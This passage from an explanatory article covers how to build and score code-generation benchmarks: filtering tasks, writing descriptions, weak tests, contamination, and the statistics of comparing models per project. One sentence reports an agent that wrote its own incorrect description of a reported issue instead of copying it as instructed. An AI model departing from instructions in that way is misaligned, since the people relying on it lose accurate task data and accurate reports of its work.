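Dropping the easy problems lowered each model's score by 18 to 23 points. Suppose a model solves 47 of 100 problems, including all 25 easy ones. Without the easy ones it solves 22 of 75, or 29%, though it is no worse at coding. The ranking stayed the same except that o3 and DeepSeek-V3, which started less than a point apart, swapped places.

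However, this kind of filter can badly distort comparisons between groups of tasks. Strong models scored higher in less common programming languages. Claude Opus 4, for example, solved 80% of the problems in Elixir and 40% of those in Python. Chou and colleagues' explanation is that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is weak in the less common languages, so it failed many easy problems there and they stayed in the set. Similarly, if a team used a weak model to remove easy tasks from several projects, some projects could look easy simply because that model did badly on them.

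The deletion check in the round-trip study also lowered scores, because it removed the roughly 40% of passages that a model could have passed without writing anything. If Allamanis and colleagues had kept those passages, a model that scores 40% on the rest could have scored up to 64% overall (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100).

### Describing the missing code

Eghbali and colleagues showed how much the description alone can affect the success rate. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, described 238 functions and then rewrote each one from that description and the rest of the file. The new code behaved like the original in 34.0% of cases. In a second version of the experiment, the model compared its code with the original, added the missing details to the description, and tried again, usually for at most five rounds. The success rate rose to 53.4% with the same functions, model and tests.

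One of the functions, `soft_br`, helps convert web pages to plain text. Its original docstring is just "Soft breaks", from which the model wrote code that outputs a new line. The real function calls another function, which marks a paragraph break, and then sets the variable `br_toggle` to two spaces. The improved description explains both steps and names the variable. It supplies facts the model needed, but it is also nearly the solution in English. A higher score after such a change may mean that the original description was incomplete, that the new one reveals the answer, or both.

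Chou and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by requiring the model that writes the descriptions to name every function and class the tests use, and by forbidding it to give hints about the solution. Even clear instructions can fail, though. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected ten of BenchMeUp's tasks about reported issues and found two in which an agent had written its own, incorrect description instead of copying the issue as instructed.

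Having people attempt some of the tasks is a good way to check whether the tasks can be solved. Computer science graduate students tried 64 of CodeBenchGen's tasks and could revise their answers after seeing the test results. They solved 81.3%, so at least that share had descriptions and tests that a person could satisfy. The rest may have been unfair or just difficult.

### Deciding what counts as correct

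HumanEval provides the best-known evidence on weak tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, created HumanEval+ by raising the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by their count, to 764. ChatGPT suggested difficult inputs, and a program made thousands of variations on them, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The reference solution supplied the right outputs. (The team also found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.)

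One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, which in Python has no guaranteed order. The numbers happened to come out in the right order for HumanEval's inputs. The new tests caught the mistake with an input where both lists are [6, 8, 1]. The answer should be [1, 6, 8], but Python puts the 8 first.

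Across 26 models, the extra tests in HumanEval+ lowered pass@k by up to 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on k. They also changed the ranking. Two open models built on CodeLLaMa 34B scored no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+.

Weak tests can affect comparisons even if they help every model equally. Suppose they let a share w of wrong programs pass. A model that really solves a share p of the tasks then scores

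p + w(1 − p)

If 20% of wrong solutions pass the tests (w = 0.2), models that solve 50% and 40% of the tasks score 60% and 52%, so their 10-point gap shrinks to 8 points. A model that solves half the tasks in each of two projects would score 50% on the project with perfect tests and 70% on the one where w is 0.4.

A team can prevent this without hundreds of tests per function. Liu and colleagues picked a subset averaging 16 tests per problem that caught wrong programs almost as well as the full set. One of their methods, mutation testing, introduces small errors into the reference code, such as changing "<" to "≤", and keeps the tests that fail as a result. Mutation testing is a stronger check than deleting the code.

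Faulty tests can also reject correct answers. Dropping the problems that DeepSeek-R1 flagged raised scores on AutoCodeBench by 5 to 7.5 points, though some of those problems may have been hard rather than faulty. Six people then checked a sample of the finished benchmark in six languages and judged 87.6% of the problems valid. If no correct answer can pass the other 12.4%, a perfect programmer would score about 88%.

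The number of attempts allowed can also change who scores higher. On the 64 CodeBenchGen tasks, GPT-4 solved 41% on the first attempt and the students solved 34%. After up to four revisions based on the test results, the students had solved 69% and GPT-4 58%. Scores after revision are therefore the better basis for comparing models for a developer who always runs the tests and sends back the errors.

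### Keeping out memorised answers

Models score higher on code they have memorised, and the simplest protection is to use recent code. In BenchMeUp's set of reported issues, 37 of the 50 tasks come from changes that developers accepted in 2026. Bouzenia and Pradel didn't test whether this lowered scores. New tasks may be harder for other reasons, such as needing larger fixes, as in SWE-bench-Live, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that a model memorised older tasks.

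Rewriting old code helps against memorisation only if the rewrite changes enough. CodeBenchGen's versions of functions share 83% of their variable names with the originals on average, so a model that has memorised the originals could still recognise most of them. Disguising SWE-bench Verified far more thoroughly lowered three models' scores by 6 to 11 points. A company with private code largely avoids the problem, unless it has sent that code to a model developer that trains on it.

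Using a model to build the tasks may also favour models from the same family. Chou and colleagues used only DeepSeek models for this and checked for bias. When DeepSeek-R1 removed the faulty problems, its score rose by 7.5 points, Gemini's by 7.1 and o3's by 6.8, so any advantage from that step was small.

### Five projects and two models

Evaluation sets that cover many projects usually have few tasks for each. CodeBenchGen has about five per repository, and BenchMeUp's Java set averages 1.6. With five tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of 22 points, so a team choosing a model for each of its projects needs far more tasks per project.

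A hypothetical company with five projects is choosing between models A and B, which score almost the same on a public benchmark. All the numbers in this example are invented. The company starts with every function longer than a few lines and applies four filters.

| Functions left | Shop | Billing | Search | Reports | Importer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,400 | 900 | 600 | 1,500 | 400 | 5,800 |
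| Tests run the function and pass in a clean environment | 1,200 | 600 | 300 | 300 | 120 | 2,520 |
| Tests fail when the function's body is missing | 720 | 360 | 180 | 180 | 72 | 1,512 |
| Tests also catch small deliberate mistakes | 500 | 250 | 125 | 125 | 50 | 1,050 |
| A developer approves the description | 400 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 840 |

Only 14% of the functions remain. Reports loses the largest share because its tests cover only a fifth of its code. Its 100 remaining functions may differ from those removed, perhaps because developers tested only the parts they found important.

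Both models then attempt the same 840 tasks. The company can ignore tasks that both models solve or both fail, since those don't affect the difference. If only A solves b tasks and only B solves c, out of n tasks, then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

For Shop, b is 60 and c is 40, so A leads by 20/400, or 5 points. The standard error is (√99)/400, or 2.5 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 3.4 points. The next table shows the scores in percent, with standard errors in parentheses.

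| Project | Model A | Model B | Only A solves | Only B solves | A's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 65.0 (2.4) | 60.0 (2.4) | 60 | 40 | 5.0 (0.1 to 9.9) |
| Billing | 50.0 (3.5) | 57.0 (3.5) | 18 | 32 | −7.0 (−13.9 to −0.1) |
| Search | 60.0 (4.9) | 55.0 (5.0) | 15 | 10 | 5.0 (−4.8 to 14.8) |
| Reports | 40.0 (4.9) | 41.0 (4.9) | 12 | 13 | −1.0 (−10.8 to 8.8) |
| Importer | 65.0 (7.5) | 55.0 (7.9) | 7 | 3 | 10.0 (−5.2 to 25.2) |
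| All tasks | 57.9 (1.7) | 56.2 (1.7) | 112 | 98 | 1.7 (−1.7 to 5.0) |

Overall, the models are too close to separate, as on the public benchmark. The intervals for Shop and Billing only just exclude zero, so they are weak evidence for using A for one and B for the other. With five projects and two equally good models, at least one interval would exclude zero by chance about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). If we use 99% intervals to allow for this, neither lead is certain. The largest lead, 10 points on Importer, is the least reliable because it comes from only 40 tasks.

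The company could reasonably start with A for Shop and B for Billing if switching costs nothing. If one model is much cheaper, these results are too weak to justify paying for the other.

### How many tasks each project needs

The number of tasks depends on how often exactly one of the models succeeds. If that share is D and the true difference is δ, the company needs about

n = 7.85 × D / δ²

tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the chance of detection. In the example, D is 25% in every project. This is what one would expect if both models solve about half the tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5.

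| Share of tasks that exactly one model solves | Tasks for a 5-point difference | Tasks for a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 471 | 118 |
| 25% | 785 | 196 |
| 40% | 1,256 | 314 |
| 50% (unrelated results) | 1,570 | 392 |

Shop and Billing have enough tasks to detect a 10-point difference, but none of the five projects has enough to reliably detect a 5-point one. Even Shop, with 400 tasks, would detect it only about half the time. Importer's 40 tasks can reliably detect only differences of 22 points or more. The 58 projects in the round-trip study have about 100 passages each, enough to detect differences of about 14 points.

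These figures assume that every task provides independent evidence, but functions from the same file often resemble each other. If tasks come in groups of m and the difference between the models has a correlation of r within a group, the company needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many tasks. With five functions per file and a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1,099 tasks instead of 785.

Looser filters would provide more tasks, but the extra ones would have weaker tests or worse descriptions. Looser filters also can't solve the problem for Importer, which has only 400 functions. For a project that small, the company could combine it with similar projects or have its developers try both models on their real work.
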